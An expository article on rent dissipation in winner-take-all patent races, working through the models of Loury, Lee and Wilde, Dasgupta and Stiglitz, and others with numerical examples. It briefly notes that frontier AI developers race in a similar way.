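# Rent dissipation in winner-take-all patent races, and other ways to reward innovators

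## What a patent race is and how a prize can be used up

A patent race is a contest in which two or more firms pursue the same invention and only the first to succeed gets the patent. *Patent races* (Belleflamme, 2014) describes firms that each choose how much to spend on research in the hope of filing first and then dominating the market. Economists have modelled such contests since the late 1970s, mainly to find out whether firms spend more or less on research than would be best for society. The answer is not obvious, because a race brings more attempts at a problem and often a quicker solution, but several firms pay for the work and only one collects the reward.

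Researchers now ask the same question about the companies developing the most advanced AI systems, because these companies spend very large sums on similar work and often reach similar results at about the same time. If much of that money goes towards getting results first, dividing the gains differently might save some of it or change the pace of development.

### The patent as a reward for being first

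A patent gives its holder the right to exclude others from making, using or selling an invention for a fixed term (Gilbert, 2006, *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*). Without this kind of protection, rivals could copy the invention and push its price down to the cost of production, and the inventor would never recover the cost of the research. The patent lets the holder charge more than the cost of production, or sell licences to others.

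Economists call the extra profit a rent, meaning what a producer receives beyond the minimum for which it would have been willing to produce. Econlib's *Gordon Tullock* gives a similar definition. A patent's rent is the profit from holding it beyond what was needed to produce and sell the patented product. The prize, V, is the value of all the rent the patent will bring in, expressed as a lump sum on the day of discovery. In the conventional view of patents, which Kitch calls the reward theory in *The Nature and Function of the Patent System*, the prospect of V draws private money into research that would otherwise go unfunded.

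The reward creates a race because it is winner-take-all, meaning that the first to succeed gets everything and the others get nothing. In *Economic Review of the Patent System*, a 1958 study for a subcommittee of the US Senate, the economist Fritz Machlup described rival research teams racing to the patent office, where the loser forfeits the right to use even an invention it made independently. Nineteenth-century critics of patents had thought this absurd. Machlup considered it economic waste, though perhaps waste that had to be tolerated for the sake of the system's benefits.

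Patent rules can intensify the race. Under the American rules that Kitch described in the 1970s, an applicant had to show only that the invention worked. A new copying process, for example, had to produce copies, but they didn't have to be legible. An inventor who waited for a better version risked losing the patent to someone else. Spending sometimes continued after the patent was awarded. Machlup noted that losers often paid for research to "invent around" the patent, and that winners paid for research into inferior alternatives to block them.

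Real patents are often weaker than this. Gilbert cites several studies which found that patents gave little protection in many industries. In those industries, a firm that finishes second can still sell its product and earn something. Most models in this field start from the simpler case in which one firm wins and the others earn nothing.

### Ten firms and one prize of 100

Suppose a patent is worth 100 and any firm can enter the race by spending 10. Suppose also that one firm is enough to make the discovery, and that extra firms don't make it more likely or make it happen sooner. Every entrant has the same chance of winning.

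| Firms in the race | Expected winnings of each | Expected profit of each | Expected profit of all together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| 2 | 50 | 40 | 80 |
| 5 | 20 | 10 | 50 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 9.1 | −0.9 | −10 |

With five firms in the race, each can expect a profit of 10, so a sixth has good reason to join. Entry stops at ten firms, when the winner gains 90 and the nine losers lose 10 each, for a total of zero. Economists call this rent dissipation, the loss of a prize's value through the cost of competing for it. Here the dissipation is full, meaning the racers as a group expect no profit.

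The sixth firm expects to win 100/6, or 16.7. Its entry lowers the expected winnings of the five firms already in the race from 20 to 16.7 each, a combined loss of 16.7. The newcomer's expected winnings therefore come entirely from its rivals, and the 10 it spends is a pure loss to the group. The part of a firm's gain that it takes from rivals without adding to the total is called business stealing. The newcomer's research is duplication, because it repeats what a rival is doing and does little to make discovery likelier or earlier.

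Efficient effort is the research spending that maximises the total value of the discovery minus all costs. In this example it is 10, the cost of a single firm, because the assumptions are deliberately harsh. If firms try different approaches, or a second attempt leads to an earlier discovery, efficient effort can easily include spending by several firms.

In *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation* (1974), the legal scholar Richard Posner used a similar example, in which ten firms each spend $100,000 pursuing a monopoly worth $1 million. He stated the two assumptions behind full dissipation. Anyone must be free to compete for the monopoly, so that expected profit falls to zero, and the cost of competing must stay constant as more people do it. If the racers instead bid up the price of something scarce, such as a specialised skill, part of their spending becomes extra income for whoever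 supplies it. The racers are no better off, but society loses less than they spend. Posner also explained why so few people had noticed these costs. Most of them fall on the losers, while observers look at the winner, whose profit resembles a lottery winner's.

### Three kinds of waste

The table shows only how too many racers can use up a prize. Racers can also use it up by each spending too much, even when nobody new can enter. A standard model of this is the Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, in which a firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If two firms compete for a prize of 100 in such a contest, each spends 25 and wins half the time, for an expected profit of 25. If they agreed to cut their spending to 12.5 each, they would still win half the time, and their expected profit would rise to 37.5. The agreement would not hold without enforcement,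 because either firm could go back up to about 23, raise its chance of winning from 50 to 65 percent, and expect a profit of nearly 42.

In this contest, the share of the prize that the racers use up depends on how many of them there are. *Optimal sequential contests* (Hinnosaar 2018) gives the standard result that n equal racers who choose their spending at the same time spend a total of (n − 1)/n of the prize. Two racers use up half of it and ten use up 90 percent, so dissipation is close to full only when there are many racers. Hinnosaar's own finding is that racers spend more in total when they move one after another and can see what earlier ones have spent, because early movers spend more to discourage those who follow. Five such racers together spend more than 24 who all move at once. Full dissipation is therefore a limiting case, and how close a real race comes to it depends on entry,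 costs and what the rivals know about each other.

The third kind of waste is making a discovery earlier than its cost justifies. It is the least intuitive of the three, because it can destroy the whole value of a prize even if only one firm ever does the work. The argument goes back to Barzel's *Optimal timing of innovations* (1968). Haddock's *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing* restates it with farmland. A farmer's labour and equipment earn 200 a year on a farm in the East. An unclaimed plot in the West would yield less than that today, but its yield is rising by 10 a year and will reach 200 in year t. The best plan is to stay in the East until year t and then move.

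If the plot belongs to whoever occupies it first, a farmer who waits that long will lose it to someone else. A farmer who moves one year early gives up 10 and secures all the later gains. Another farmer will then move two years early, and the date keeps getting earlier. At an interest rate of 10 percent, this stops ten years before t, when the plot yields only 100. Valued in year t, the gains from then on are worth 1,100, and the losses from the ten years before, with interest, also come to 1,100. The entire surplus is lost, even though only one farmer moved and nobody duplicated anything.

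Barzel argued that inventions can behave in the same way. An idea may become cheaper to develop, or more valuable, each year, but firms that fear coming second develop it too early. Haddock saw this as a reason why patents expire. On the numbers above, if the farmer's exclusive title lapsed ten years after t, the gains available would fall to about 252, and it would be worth moving only about five years early. Eliminating the title altogether would go too far, at least for inventions. Unlike a plot of land that everyone can see, an invention has to be found, and few firms will pay for the search without some reward.

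Later work has qualified the claim that competition always speeds up patenting. In a model by Hopenhayn and Squintani, patenting discloses a firm's technology to future competitors, and firms may patent too early or too late.

### What the prize is worth to the winner and to everyone else

The examples so far have counted only the racers' money. The invention also has a value to society, which includes what customers gain beyond the price they pay. This social value can be higher or lower than V.

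Suppose the invention in the ten-firm example is worth 300 to society, of which the patent holder can collect 100. The race uses up the holder's 100, but customers keep the other 200. Society can therefore gain a lot even when the rent is fully dissipated, although here it gains 90 less than if one firm had done the work alone. Now suppose the research costs 150 instead of 10. No firm will pay 150 for a prize of 100, so an invention worth 300 never gets made. This is the traditional worry that there is too little research, and Gilbert supports it by reporting that studies find a higher social than private return to research spending.

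When rivals are close behind, the gap is the opposite one, and the patent can be worth more to the winner than its lead is worth to society. Say that an invention brings society 10 a year and that the next firm would have made it two years later. The value of the lead is what society gains from having the invention those two years earlier, or about 20. The winner's patent may still be worth 100, because it covers all the years in which the rival's version would otherwise have been on sale. A firm deciding how hard to race will weigh its costs against 100, though society gains only about 20 from its coming first.

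Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity*, gave the general form of this argument. Someone who learns a fact before others do can trade on it, and much of the profit is a transfer from people who did not know. Hirshleifer's example is a horse race that costs $100 to run and gives society $5 worth of knowledge about which horse is fastest. An owner who stands to gain $90 would not stage the race alone, but several owners, each convinced of having the best horse, would stage it together. Hirshleifer concluded that private spending on research can be too high or too low, because an inventor's gains at other people's expense have no fixed relation to the invention's real benefits.

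### From monopoly and theft to the models of 1979 and 1980

The idea that competition can use up a prize came from the study of monopoly. Economists had long measured a monopoly's harm by the sales its high price prevents. They left out the extra money paid by customers who still bought, because they saw it as only a transfer to the monopolist. Measured this way, the harm looked tiny. One well-known estimate for the United States in the 1950s was about 0.1 percent of national output.

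Tullock, in *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967, reprinted 2008), challenged that way of counting. Theft is also a transfer, but thieves use time and tools to steal and householders buy locks, and those resources produce nothing. Firms likewise spend real resources to win monopolies and tariffs. Anne Krueger later named this behaviour rent-seeking.

Posner, whose working paper appeared as a journal article in 1975, tried to estimate the cost. If competition for monopoly turns the whole transfer into cost, the older estimate of 0.1 percent becomes about 3.4 percent. Posner did not trust this figure, because the older estimate had inferred monopoly prices from high profits, and on this theory most of the profit would already have been spent on getting the monopoly. He also allowed that some of this spending is useful. Airlines that could not compete on price under regulation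 competed on service, which gave passengers some benefit. Patents were a more important exception, because a market without them may produce too few inventions, and the prospect of a monopoly can correct that.

That exception left open how much research a patent should attract, and from how many firms. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, addressed this with a formal model of firms racing to make a discovery whose date is uncertain. In 1980, Tom Lee and Louis Wilde published a version that changed how firms pay for research, and Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz published an analysis of uncertainty and the speed of research.

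## Loury's model: how rivals spend the value of the prize

In the ten-firm example, the extra firms did not make the discovery more likely or earlier, so all their spending was wasted. In real research, a second laboratory usually improves the odds that somebody succeeds this year, and an earlier discovery is worth something. Loury included this benefit in a formal model of the race and found that competing firms still spend too much. The model can also be used to calculate how much of their spending speeds up the discovery and how much only shifts the prize from one firm to another.

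### Spending buys a chance of discovery

Loury's race has n identical firms. Each one chooses an amount x to spend on research and pays all of it at the start, as it would to build a laboratory. This spending determines the firm's hazard rate of discovery, h(x), which is the chance per unit of time that it succeeds, given that it has not succeeded yet. The discovery date is random, with an expected wait of 1/h. A firm with a hazard rate of 0.5 a year waits two years on average, but it could succeed next week or still have nothing after five years.

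The hazard rate stays constant throughout the race, so a firm that has worked for five years without success is in the same position as on its first day. Doraszelski (2003) calls such races memoryless, because the knowledge a firm has built up does not affect how hard it works now. This is a drastic simplification, since no firm in Loury's model can be ahead of another, and races with a leader need a different model. It also means each firm makes only one decision, which keeps the mathematics short.

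Loury also assumes that one firm's luck is independent of another's, so their hazard rates add up. If a firm has two rivals with hazard rates of 0.2 and 0.3, the rivals' combined hazard rate, a, is 0.5. The hazard rate for the first discovery by any firm, including this one, is a + h(x), where h(x) is the firm's own hazard rate.

A firm that spends nothing has a hazard rate of zero, and at high levels of spending each additional dollar raises the rate by less. At low levels, Loury allows for economies of scale, where doubling spending x more than doubles the hazard rate h. For example, half a laboratory may produce no results. These initial economies strongly affect how many firms enter.

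### Expected profit

For a firm to win at time t, nobody can have succeeded before then. The probability of that is e^(−(a + h)t), which shrinks as time passes and shrinks faster when the racers' total hazard rate is high. The chance that the firm then succeeds in the next short interval, dt, is h dt. A prize of V received at time t is worth V e^(−rt) at the start of the race, where r is the interest rate. Multiplying these terms together and adding them up over all possible dates gives the firm's expected winnings:

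∫ V h e^(−(a + r + h)t) dt = V h / (a + r + h)

The firm's expected profit is this amount minus what it spent:

expected profit = V h(x) / (a + r + h(x)) − x

Loury's formula has an additional r in the denominator because his V is a yearly income that the winner receives forever, which is worth V/r as a lump sum. Here V remains the lump-sum value of the prize on the day of discovery.

The interest rate is added to a in the denominator, as if it were the hazard rate of one more rival. Jensen (2015), in *Existence, Uniqueness, and Comparative Statics in Contests*, compares it to the house in a gambling game, a player who makes no decisions but may take the prize. In a patent race, the house's winnings are the part of the prize's value that the racers lose by waiting for it.

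### How much each firm spends

A firm keeps raising its spending until the last unit of money brings in exactly one unit of expected winnings. This gives the first-order condition:

V h′(x) (a + r) / (a + r + h(x))² = 1

The term h′(x) is the increase in the hazard rate from one more unit of spending. The rivals' hazard rate, a, appears in both the numerator and the denominator because rivals have two opposite effects on the firm. They give it a reason to hurry, but they also make its spending less likely to win the prize. The first effect is stronger only when the firm's own hazard rate exceeds a + r. In a race between two or more identical firms, the rivals' combined hazard rate is at least as high as the firm's own, so additional rivals discourage it from spending.

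Loury's first result is that in equilibrium, where no firm can gain by changing its own spending, each firm spends less as the number of firms grows. Discovery still comes earlier on average, because the extra firms contribute more than the existing ones cut back. To show this, Loury needs a stability condition that when one firm spends slightly more, the others respond with only small cuts.

Jensen extended the analysis to firms with different costs, abilities and prizes. If returns to research never increase, the race has exactly one equilibrium, and a new entrant always raises the total hazard rate. Jensen also found an exception to the discouragement effect, which is that a firm with at least an even chance of winning against all its opponents combined, including the house, spends more when a new rival enters.

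### The race in numbers

The following figures are an illustration and do not come from Loury. Suppose the prize is worth 100, the interest rate is 5 percent a year, and each unit of spending adds 0.05 to a firm's yearly hazard rate, so that h = 0.05x. Returns to research are therefore constant, which is simpler than Loury's assumption. If X is the total spending of all firms, the 0.05 cancels out and one firm's expected profit becomes

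100x / (1 + X) − x

The firms' joint profit is 100X/(1 + X) − X. If we assume for now that the discovery is worth the same to society as to the winner, this is also society's surplus. One more unit of total spending adds 100/(1 + X)² to the discovery's expected value, which equals the unit's cost of 1 when X is 9. The efficient level of total spending is therefore 9.

Competing firms do not stop there. With n equal firms, the first-order condition becomes 100(1 + (n − 1)x) = (1 + nx)². Solving it for different numbers of firms gives these results, rounded to whole numbers except for the waiting times:

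| Firms | Spending of each | Total spending | Expected wait | Value of the discovery, allowing for the wait | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 2.2 years | 90 | 81 |
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 4.8 months | 98 | 48 |
| 5 | 16 | 79 | 3.0 months | 99 | 20 |
| 10 | 9 | 89 | 2.7 months | 99 | 10 |
| Free entry | close to 0 | 99 | 2.4 months | 99 | 0 |

A lone firm spends the efficient amount, because it receives the whole value of the discovery and has no rivals. When a second firm enters, total spending rises from 9 to 50. The extra 41 brings the discovery forward by almost 22 months, which is worth 8. Going from two firms to ten raises spending by another 39 and brings the discovery forward by about two more months, which is worth less than 1.

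The lone firm also illustrates Jensen's exception. It has a 90 percent chance of winning against the house, and it raises its spending from 9 to 25 when its first rival enters. Loury's result, that each firm spends less as more firms enter, applies only once there are two firms.

### Why each firm spends too much

Loury's second result is that, for any given number of competing firms, each spends more than is socially optimal. A firm that raises its hazard rate lowers every rival's expected profit but has no reason to count that loss. A planner choosing one spending level for all firms would count it, so the planner's first-order condition has an extra negative term for the losses of the other n − 1 firms, and the planner chooses a lower spending level.

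In the two-firm race, when each firm spends 25, one more unit of spending raises a firm's expected winnings by exactly 1. Only 0.04 of that comes from making the discovery earlier. The other 0.96 is business stealing, since it comes out of the rival's expected winnings.

This result depends on the loser receiving nothing. *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races* (Doraszelski, 2008) showed that firms may spend too little when losers can profit from imitating the winner. Loury's result also depends on the discovery being worth no more to society than to the winner. If the discovery were worth 300 to society while the prize stayed at 100, efficient spending in the example would rise from 9 to about 16. Two firms would still spend far too much, but mainly because research in this example is so productive that they can expect success within five months.

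Suppose research is slower, so that each unit of spending adds only 0.0025 to the yearly hazard rate, a twentieth of the earlier figure. If society values the discovery at 100, efficient spending is about 25, with an expected wait of 16 years. Two firms spend about 45 and cut the wait to just under nine years. Their surplus is 24 out of a possible 31, a much smaller loss than in the fast race. If society values the discovery at 300, efficient spending is about 57, and two firms competing for a prize of 100 spend too little. Free entry would raise total spending to 80, which is again too much.

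Loury's result therefore describes how firms affect one another, and it does not establish that an economy as a whole does too much research. In *Innovation*, their survey of the economics of innovation, Bryan and Williams list racing among the reasons research spending can be too high. They also report that the gap between social and private returns to research remains large even after allowing for racing and business stealing. Both can be true, because the benefits to customers and later inventors may outweigh the waste from racing.

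### Too many firms

In the example, a very small firm makes a profit whenever total spending is below 99, so with free entry, firms keep entering until total spending reaches 99 and the surplus is gone. Strictly speaking, this takes an unlimited number of firms, each spending almost nothing. Loury found that for any research technology without economies of scale, expected profit likewise shrinks with every new firm but reaches zero only in the limit.

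Initial economies of scale make the outcome more realistic, because firms can no longer be tiny and profit reaches zero with a limited number of them. Suppose every firm in the example must first spend 3.9 on a laboratory before any of its research can succeed. Five firms then enter, and each spends about 16 on research on top of the laboratory. Their expected winnings just cover their costs. If a sixth firm joined, each of the six would expect to lose a little over 1.

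These five firms spend nearly 99 in total, almost exactly as much as an unlimited number of firms did before. A single firm would have spent 12.9, including its laboratory, and left a surplus of about 77. The waste now includes both research spending far above 9 and four more laboratories than the discovery required.

In Loury's general version, free entry also leaves every firm smaller than the size at which research costs least per unit of hazard. Fewer, larger firms could reach the same total hazard rate for less money. Loury describes this as excess capacity. Too many firms enter whenever there are initial economies of scale, but the efficient number depends on the technology. If returns to research diminish quickly, one very large laboratory is a poor way to get results, and the efficient number of firms may be well above one.

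### The race as a lottery

As the interest rate approaches zero, r drops out of the formula for expected profit, which becomes V h(x)/(a + h(x)) − x. With constant returns, a firm's share of the total hazard rate is the same as its share of total spending, so this simplifies to

V x/X − x

This is the Tullock contest, in which every unit of spending works like a lottery ticket. The first-order condition for one firm is V(X − x)/X² = 1. Adding up the conditions for all n firms gives V(n − 1)/X = n, and therefore the standard result for total spending:

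X = V (n − 1)/n

Total spending in the patent race, about 50 with two firms and 89 with ten, is close to what this formula gives, because discovery comes so quickly that interest at 5 percent hardly matters. In the slower race, the house has a better chance and firms spend less, about 72 in total when there are ten of them.

The link between patent races and rent-seeking extends beyond this case. Baye and Hoppe (2003), in *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games*, showed under what conditions firms in a patent race face the same choices and payoffs as people competing for a political favour. Contests for the best idea can also have this structure. In the model in Drugov, Ryvkin and Zhang's *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024), each firm draws ideas at random and enters its best one. A firm that pays for a fifth of all the draws has a one-in-five chance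 of drawing the best idea, as it would with lottery tickets.

Economists can therefore use results about rent-seeking to predict how firms in a patent race will behave, but these results are less useful for judging how much of the firms' effort is wasted. When the interest rate is zero, a late discovery is worth as much as an early one, so a very small research effort would be enough and almost everything the rivals spend is waste. When the interest rate is positive, some of the same spending is useful because it brings the discovery sooner. The amount of waste can thus differ considerably between two races with nearly identical spending.

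### Costs that stop when somebody wins

In Loury's model, firms pay all their costs in advance. This is realistic for a laboratory or a large machine, but salaries and materials are running costs, which a firm can stop paying once a rival has won. Lee and Wilde therefore changed the model so that each firm pays a fixed entry cost, F, and spends x per year until one firm makes the discovery.

Allowing for interest, the expected length of the race is 1/(a + r + h), so the expected running cost is x/(a + r + h). Expected profit becomes

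(V h(x) − x) / (a + r + h(x)) − F

A more active rival still reduces the firm's chance of winning, but it also shortens the period over which the firm has to pay. As a result, each firm in Lee and Wilde's model spends more per year as the number of rivals rises, which reverses Loury's first result.

In *Dynamic R&D Competition*, Grossman and Shapiro (1985) explain why a firm works harder when its rival does. A firm still in the race has a valuable chance of winning later. When it makes the discovery, it gives up that chance and receives the prize, V. Its gain from success is therefore V minus the value of still being in the race. The firm raises its effort until the marginal cost of increasing its hazard rate, the chance of discovery per unit of time, equals this gain. If the rival works harder, being in the race is worth less, so the firm gains more from success and raises its own effort.

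Another example shows the effect. The prize is still 100 and the interest rate is still 5 percent, but a firm now pays 200h² a year for a hazard rate of h, so doubling the hazard rate quadruples the cost. The example leaves out the entry cost for now. The last column of the table gives the profit that the same firms could expect if they chose their spending together.

| Firms | Yearly spending of each | Expected wait | Joint profit when competing | Joint profit when coordinating |
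|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 8.6 years | 54 | 54 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 2.8 years | 56 | 64 |
| 10 | 11.2 | 5 months | 51 | 82 |

Each firm spends more per year with every added rival, whereas in Loury's version spending per firm fell from 25 with two firms to 9 with ten. Competition also does less damage here. Two competing firms have a slightly higher joint profit than one firm alone, because two moderate research programmes are cheaper than one very intensive programme with the same total hazard rate. The waste is the difference between the last two columns. Two firms that coordinated would each spend 1.6 a year and wait nearly six years for the discovery.

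Entry costs can still consume most of the profit. With ten firms, each expects to earn just over 5 before paying to enter. If entry costs 5, a tenth firm will enter but an eleventh will not. Together, the ten firms pay 50 to enter and keep an expected profit of about 1.5.

Lee and Wilde also overturned Loury's finding about excess capacity. In their model, firms end up larger than the size at which research costs least per unit of hazard, rather than smaller as in Loury's, because a firm can cover its entry cost only beyond that size. As in Loury's model, when the number of firms is fixed, each spends more than is socially optimal, and free entry attracts too many firms when research has initial economies of scale. A firm's reaction to one more rival depends on whether its costs are mostly sunk at the start or continue until the race ends, but in both models it ignores how its own effort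 reduces its rivals' chances of winning.

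## Dasgupta and Stiglitz on speed and risk, and races with a leader

Loury, and then Lee and Wilde, studied how much competing firms spend on research. Firms also choose how fast to work and how much risk to take, and one of them may already hold a monopoly that the invention threatens. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) found in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* that competing firms may work too fast while taking too little risk, and that a monopolist can sometimes gain by inventing first to keep rivals out. Later work supports the claim about speed, but the claims about risk and monopoly depend heavily on the details of the race.

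### A race with a known finishing date

Suppose research involves no luck, so a firm that spends more finishes sooner and knows exactly when. Two firms will not both enter such a race, because the one due to finish second is certain to get nothing. Only one firm does the research, but the threat of entry makes it spend so much that no profit remains. If its plan left it a profit, an outsider could spend slightly more, finish slightly earlier and take the patent.

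Suppose a patent is worth 100, the interest rate is 5 percent, and a firm that spends x finishes after 400/x years. A firm with no potential rivals would spend 33 and finish in about 12 years. Discounted to the start, the patent would be worth 55, leaving a profit of about 22. Under the threat of entry, the firm would spend 77, finish in just over five years and make no profit. The extra 44 in spending brings the invention forward by seven years, which raises the patent's discounted value by only 23.

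As in Barzel's argument about timing, the whole rent disappears even though nobody duplicates any work. This result holds only if outsiders are exactly as well placed as the firm doing the research.

### When the date is uncertain

When luck affects who wins, several firms can do research at the same time, because each has some chance of finishing first. Dasgupta and Stiglitz found that competition in research then increases innovation, possibly beyond what is best for society.

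The excess comes from the gap between the prize and the value of the lead. This gap is widest when rivals would soon have succeeded anyway. Suppose the patent is worth 100 and the interest rate is 5 percent. If the rivals' combined hazard rate is 0.5 a year, a firm that succeeds today adds only 9 to the value society could have expected from its rivals. If their hazard rate is 0.05, the firm adds 50.

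These figures assume constant hazard rates, but the conclusion about speed does not depend on that assumption. In *Distributional Competition*, Whitmeyer (2026) let each firm choose any distribution of breakthrough dates, including some chance of never succeeding. A firm might aim for a near-certain result in year five, or for a small chance next month and a long wait otherwise. More ambitious distributions cost more. Under fairly general conditions on these costs, Whitmeyer proved that a competing firm is at least as likely to have succeeded by every possible deadline as it would be under an efficient plan.

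Whitmeyer's efficient plan keeps the same number of firms and gives them all the same distribution, so it leaves open whether some laboratories should close. Whitmeyer's result, like Loury's on overspending, depends on the invention being worth no more to society than to the winner.

### Too little risk or too much

A firm can work faster without taking more risk. If a change of plan brings every possible discovery date forward by a year, the research is faster but the date is just as uncertain. Whitmeyer's comparison of private and efficient research therefore shows whether firms work too fast or too slowly, but not whether they choose too narrow or too wide a spread of dates.

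An invented example shows how firms can take too little risk. Two firms want the same patent, and each chooses one of two projects. The safe project has a 90 percent chance of success and leads to a product worth 100. The risky project has a 50 percent chance of success and leads to a product worth 150. If both firms succeed, each is equally likely to have been first. The table gives one firm's expected winnings.

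| Firm's own project | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses risky |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 49.5 | 67.5 |
| Risky | 41.3 | 56.3 |

The safe project pays better whatever the rival does, so both firms choose it and their joint winnings are 99. If both chose the risky project, their expected joint winnings would be 112.5. When one firm switches from risky to safe and its rival stays with risky, the firm that switches gains about 11, but the rival loses 15 because it wins the patent less often. Cabral (1994), in *Bias in Market Research-and-Development Portfolios*, likewise found too little risk-taking in a contest to develop a new product, and noted that much earlier theory had concluded the opposite.

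In *Is the Market Biased Against Risky R&D?*, part of that earlier theory, Klette and de Meza (1986) directly disputed Dasgupta and Stiglitz's result. They showed that when invention times are symmetric, meaning that a project is as likely to finish early by some amount as late by the same amount, competing firms never take less risk than is efficient and may take more.

An example with three firms shows why. Each can finish in exactly five years or choose an approach that is equally likely to take four years or six. If two firms gamble and the third chooses the certain date, the third wins only a quarter of the time, because both gambles must fail. If it gambles too, it wins a third of the time. With a prize of 100, and ignoring interest, the firm would pay up to about 8 for the gamble. But the expected date of the first discovery is 4.25 years whether or not the third firm gambles, so society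 gains nothing from its choice. The firm gambles because a winner-take-all race rewards it for finishing very early and makes a very late finish no worse than a narrow defeat.

The disagreement reflects different kinds of risk. Firms may avoid projects that could fail altogether and still gamble too much on timing, so we can't conclude that races generally make research too cautious. Whitmeyer's results for contests ranked by performance also suggest more gambling. For a broad class of costs, dividing a fixed prize fund more unequally raises average performance but makes performance riskier.

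### When a monopolist gains by inventing first

Dasgupta and Stiglitz showed that a monopolist may keep its monopoly by inventing before potential competitors can. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery developed this argument in a 1982 article on pre-emptive patenting. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, explains their model as an auction in which the firm willing to spend the most wins the patent.

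Suppose a monopolist earns 100, and an outsider could use a new patent to enter the market, leaving each firm with 40. The outsider will bid up to 40 for the patent. The monopolist will bid up to 60, because losing the patent would reduce its profit from 100 to 40. The monopolist outbids the outsider whenever a monopoly earns more than two competitors combined. It may then leave the invention unused, since it wanted the patent to stop someone else from using it.

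The auction leaves out uncertainty, and Jennifer Reinganum objected in 1983 that including it could reverse the result. A bidder in an auction knows that if it does not buy the patent, its rival will. In an uncertain race, both firms may work for years without success, and the monopolist meanwhile keeps its existing profit. Kenneth Arrow had pointed out in 1962 that the profits from a monopolist's invention partly replace profits it already earns. *Competition and Sequential Research and Development* (2025) calls this the replacement effect.

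If, for example, an invention would make the old product worthless and create a new monopoly worth 150, an outsider gains 150 by making it. A monopolist already earning profits worth 100 gains only 50 compared with no discovery, although it gains 150 compared with losing the race. The outsider therefore has a stronger reason to hurry if nobody else is close to success. Gilbert and Newbery replied that the order in which firms move, not uncertainty, caused the reversal. Vickers concluded that no assumption about that order is fully satisfactory when each firm decides only once.

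The argument also assumes that firms cannot sell patents afterwards, as Salant (1982) noted in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*. If they can, an outsider that is better at research wins the race and sells the patent to the monopolist. In the example, any price between 40 and 60 would leave both better off than if the outsider entered the market. The monopoly survives, but the monopolist no longer wastes money on research that others could do more cheaply. Vickers also found that pre-emption becomes harder when several firms already share the market, because each would rather another firm paid to keep entrants out. A joint venture can solve this problem, but the firms have reason to form one only if the patent does not offer a major cost reduction.

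### Free entry into research that lowers costs

In Dasgupta and Stiglitz's other 1980 paper, *Industrial Structure and the Nature of Innovative Activity*, each firm pays for research that lowers its own production costs, and all the firms then compete in the same market. They do not race for one patent, so no firm wins or loses outright, but they still duplicate research because each pays separately for similar improvements.

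In the main example, a firm that spends x on research produces each unit at a cost of βx^(−α). The constant β sets the general level of costs, and α measures how much research reduces them. The market price falls by ε percent when total output rises by 1 percent. If n equal firms choose their output independently, the gap between price and unit production cost is ε/n of the price.

With free entry, this margin just pays for the research, so ε/n is also the share of sales that firms spend on research. Each firm adds research until one more unit of spending saves one unit of production cost, which happens when its research spending equals α times its production costs. Together these conditions determine both research spending and the number of firms:

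research as a share of sales = α/(1 + α)

n = ε(1 + α)/α

If α is 0.25 and ε is 1, the market has room for five firms. Suppose customers spend 100 in total. Each firm then sells 20 worth of goods, spends 16 on production and 4 on research, and makes no profit. Total research spending is 20, but production costs per unit are only as low as a single research programme of 4 could make them. A planner who set the price equal to production cost and paid for research separately would spend 25 on one programme and let every producer use the results. Production costs per unit are 58 percent higher in the market than under this plan.

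In this case firms duplicate each other's research and also do too little in total. If ε is 2 instead, because customers respond less to price, ten firms enter and their total spending is about 17 percent above the efficient level. Each programme is still 12 percent of the efficient size, and unit costs are about 71 percent too high. Total research spending is therefore a poor guide to how much firms have learned.

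Industries with few firms may spend a larger share of sales on research even if concentration does not cause the higher spending. In the formulas, a higher α makes research more productive, which raises the research share and leaves room for fewer firms. Because both effects come from the technology, a policy that only reduced the number of firms would not necessarily increase research.

### When past progress counts

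*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983), which Stiglitz co-wrote, drops Loury's assumption of a memoryless race. In its first model, a firm's hazard rate rises with the time it has spent on research. The prize is large enough for one firm to profit, but not for two firms that both stay until the end. One firm starts slightly earlier than the other.

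The later firm never enters, even though it could still win by luck. If both firms stayed in, the earlier firm would be the first to have enough experience to expect a profit even with its rival still competing. It would then have no reason to leave, and the later firm, still expecting a loss, would have to quit. The later firm can foresee this, so it stays out from the start, and the earlier firm proceeds as if it had no rival. Fudenberg and colleagues call this ε-preemption, where ε stands for an arbitrarily small lead.

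The outcome changes if a follower can overtake the leader. In their two-stage model, firms need a preliminary invention before they can begin work on a patentable design. A less experienced firm may be lucky and finish the first stage first, which can push the former leader out of the race. This possibility can make it worthwhile to compete from behind, at least for a time. A follower with access to a risky approach may also stay in, since one success could put it ahead.

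Overtaking is also possible when firms learn about each other's work only after a delay. In the third model, the first firm to complete a given number of research steps wins. In each period, a firm can stop, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost of one. It sees what its rival did in earlier periods but not what the rival is doing now. Firms that are tied generally work at full speed when the finish is near enough. A firm two or more steps behind drops out, and the leader slows to one step per period.

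This example uses their rules with invented numbers. The prize is 100, one step costs 6, and two steps in the same period cost 15. The leading firm, or each firm if they are tied, has six steps left.

| Position | Total spending | Periods until discovery | Expected joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied | 90 | 3 | 10 |
| One firm at least two steps ahead | 36 | 6 | 64 |

The close race costs 54 more and finishes three periods sooner, so the extra speed is worth its cost only if those periods are worth at least 54 to society. If the tied firms had eight steps left, full speed all the way would cost each firm 60, which is more than its half of the prize. Each would then choose its effort at random, and both would expect no profit. Two racers can therefore use up the entire prize, compared with half in the simple Tullock contest with two racers.

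When the leader is one step ahead, both firms choose their moves at random, as in a bluffing game. Suppose the leader has three steps left and the follower four. If the leader always took the cheaper single step, the follower would catch up. If the leader always took two steps, the follower would quit, and the leader would then prefer to save money by taking one. With the same costs, the leader takes the single step 43 percent of the time, and the follower quits 93 percent of the time. The follower's expected profit is zero.

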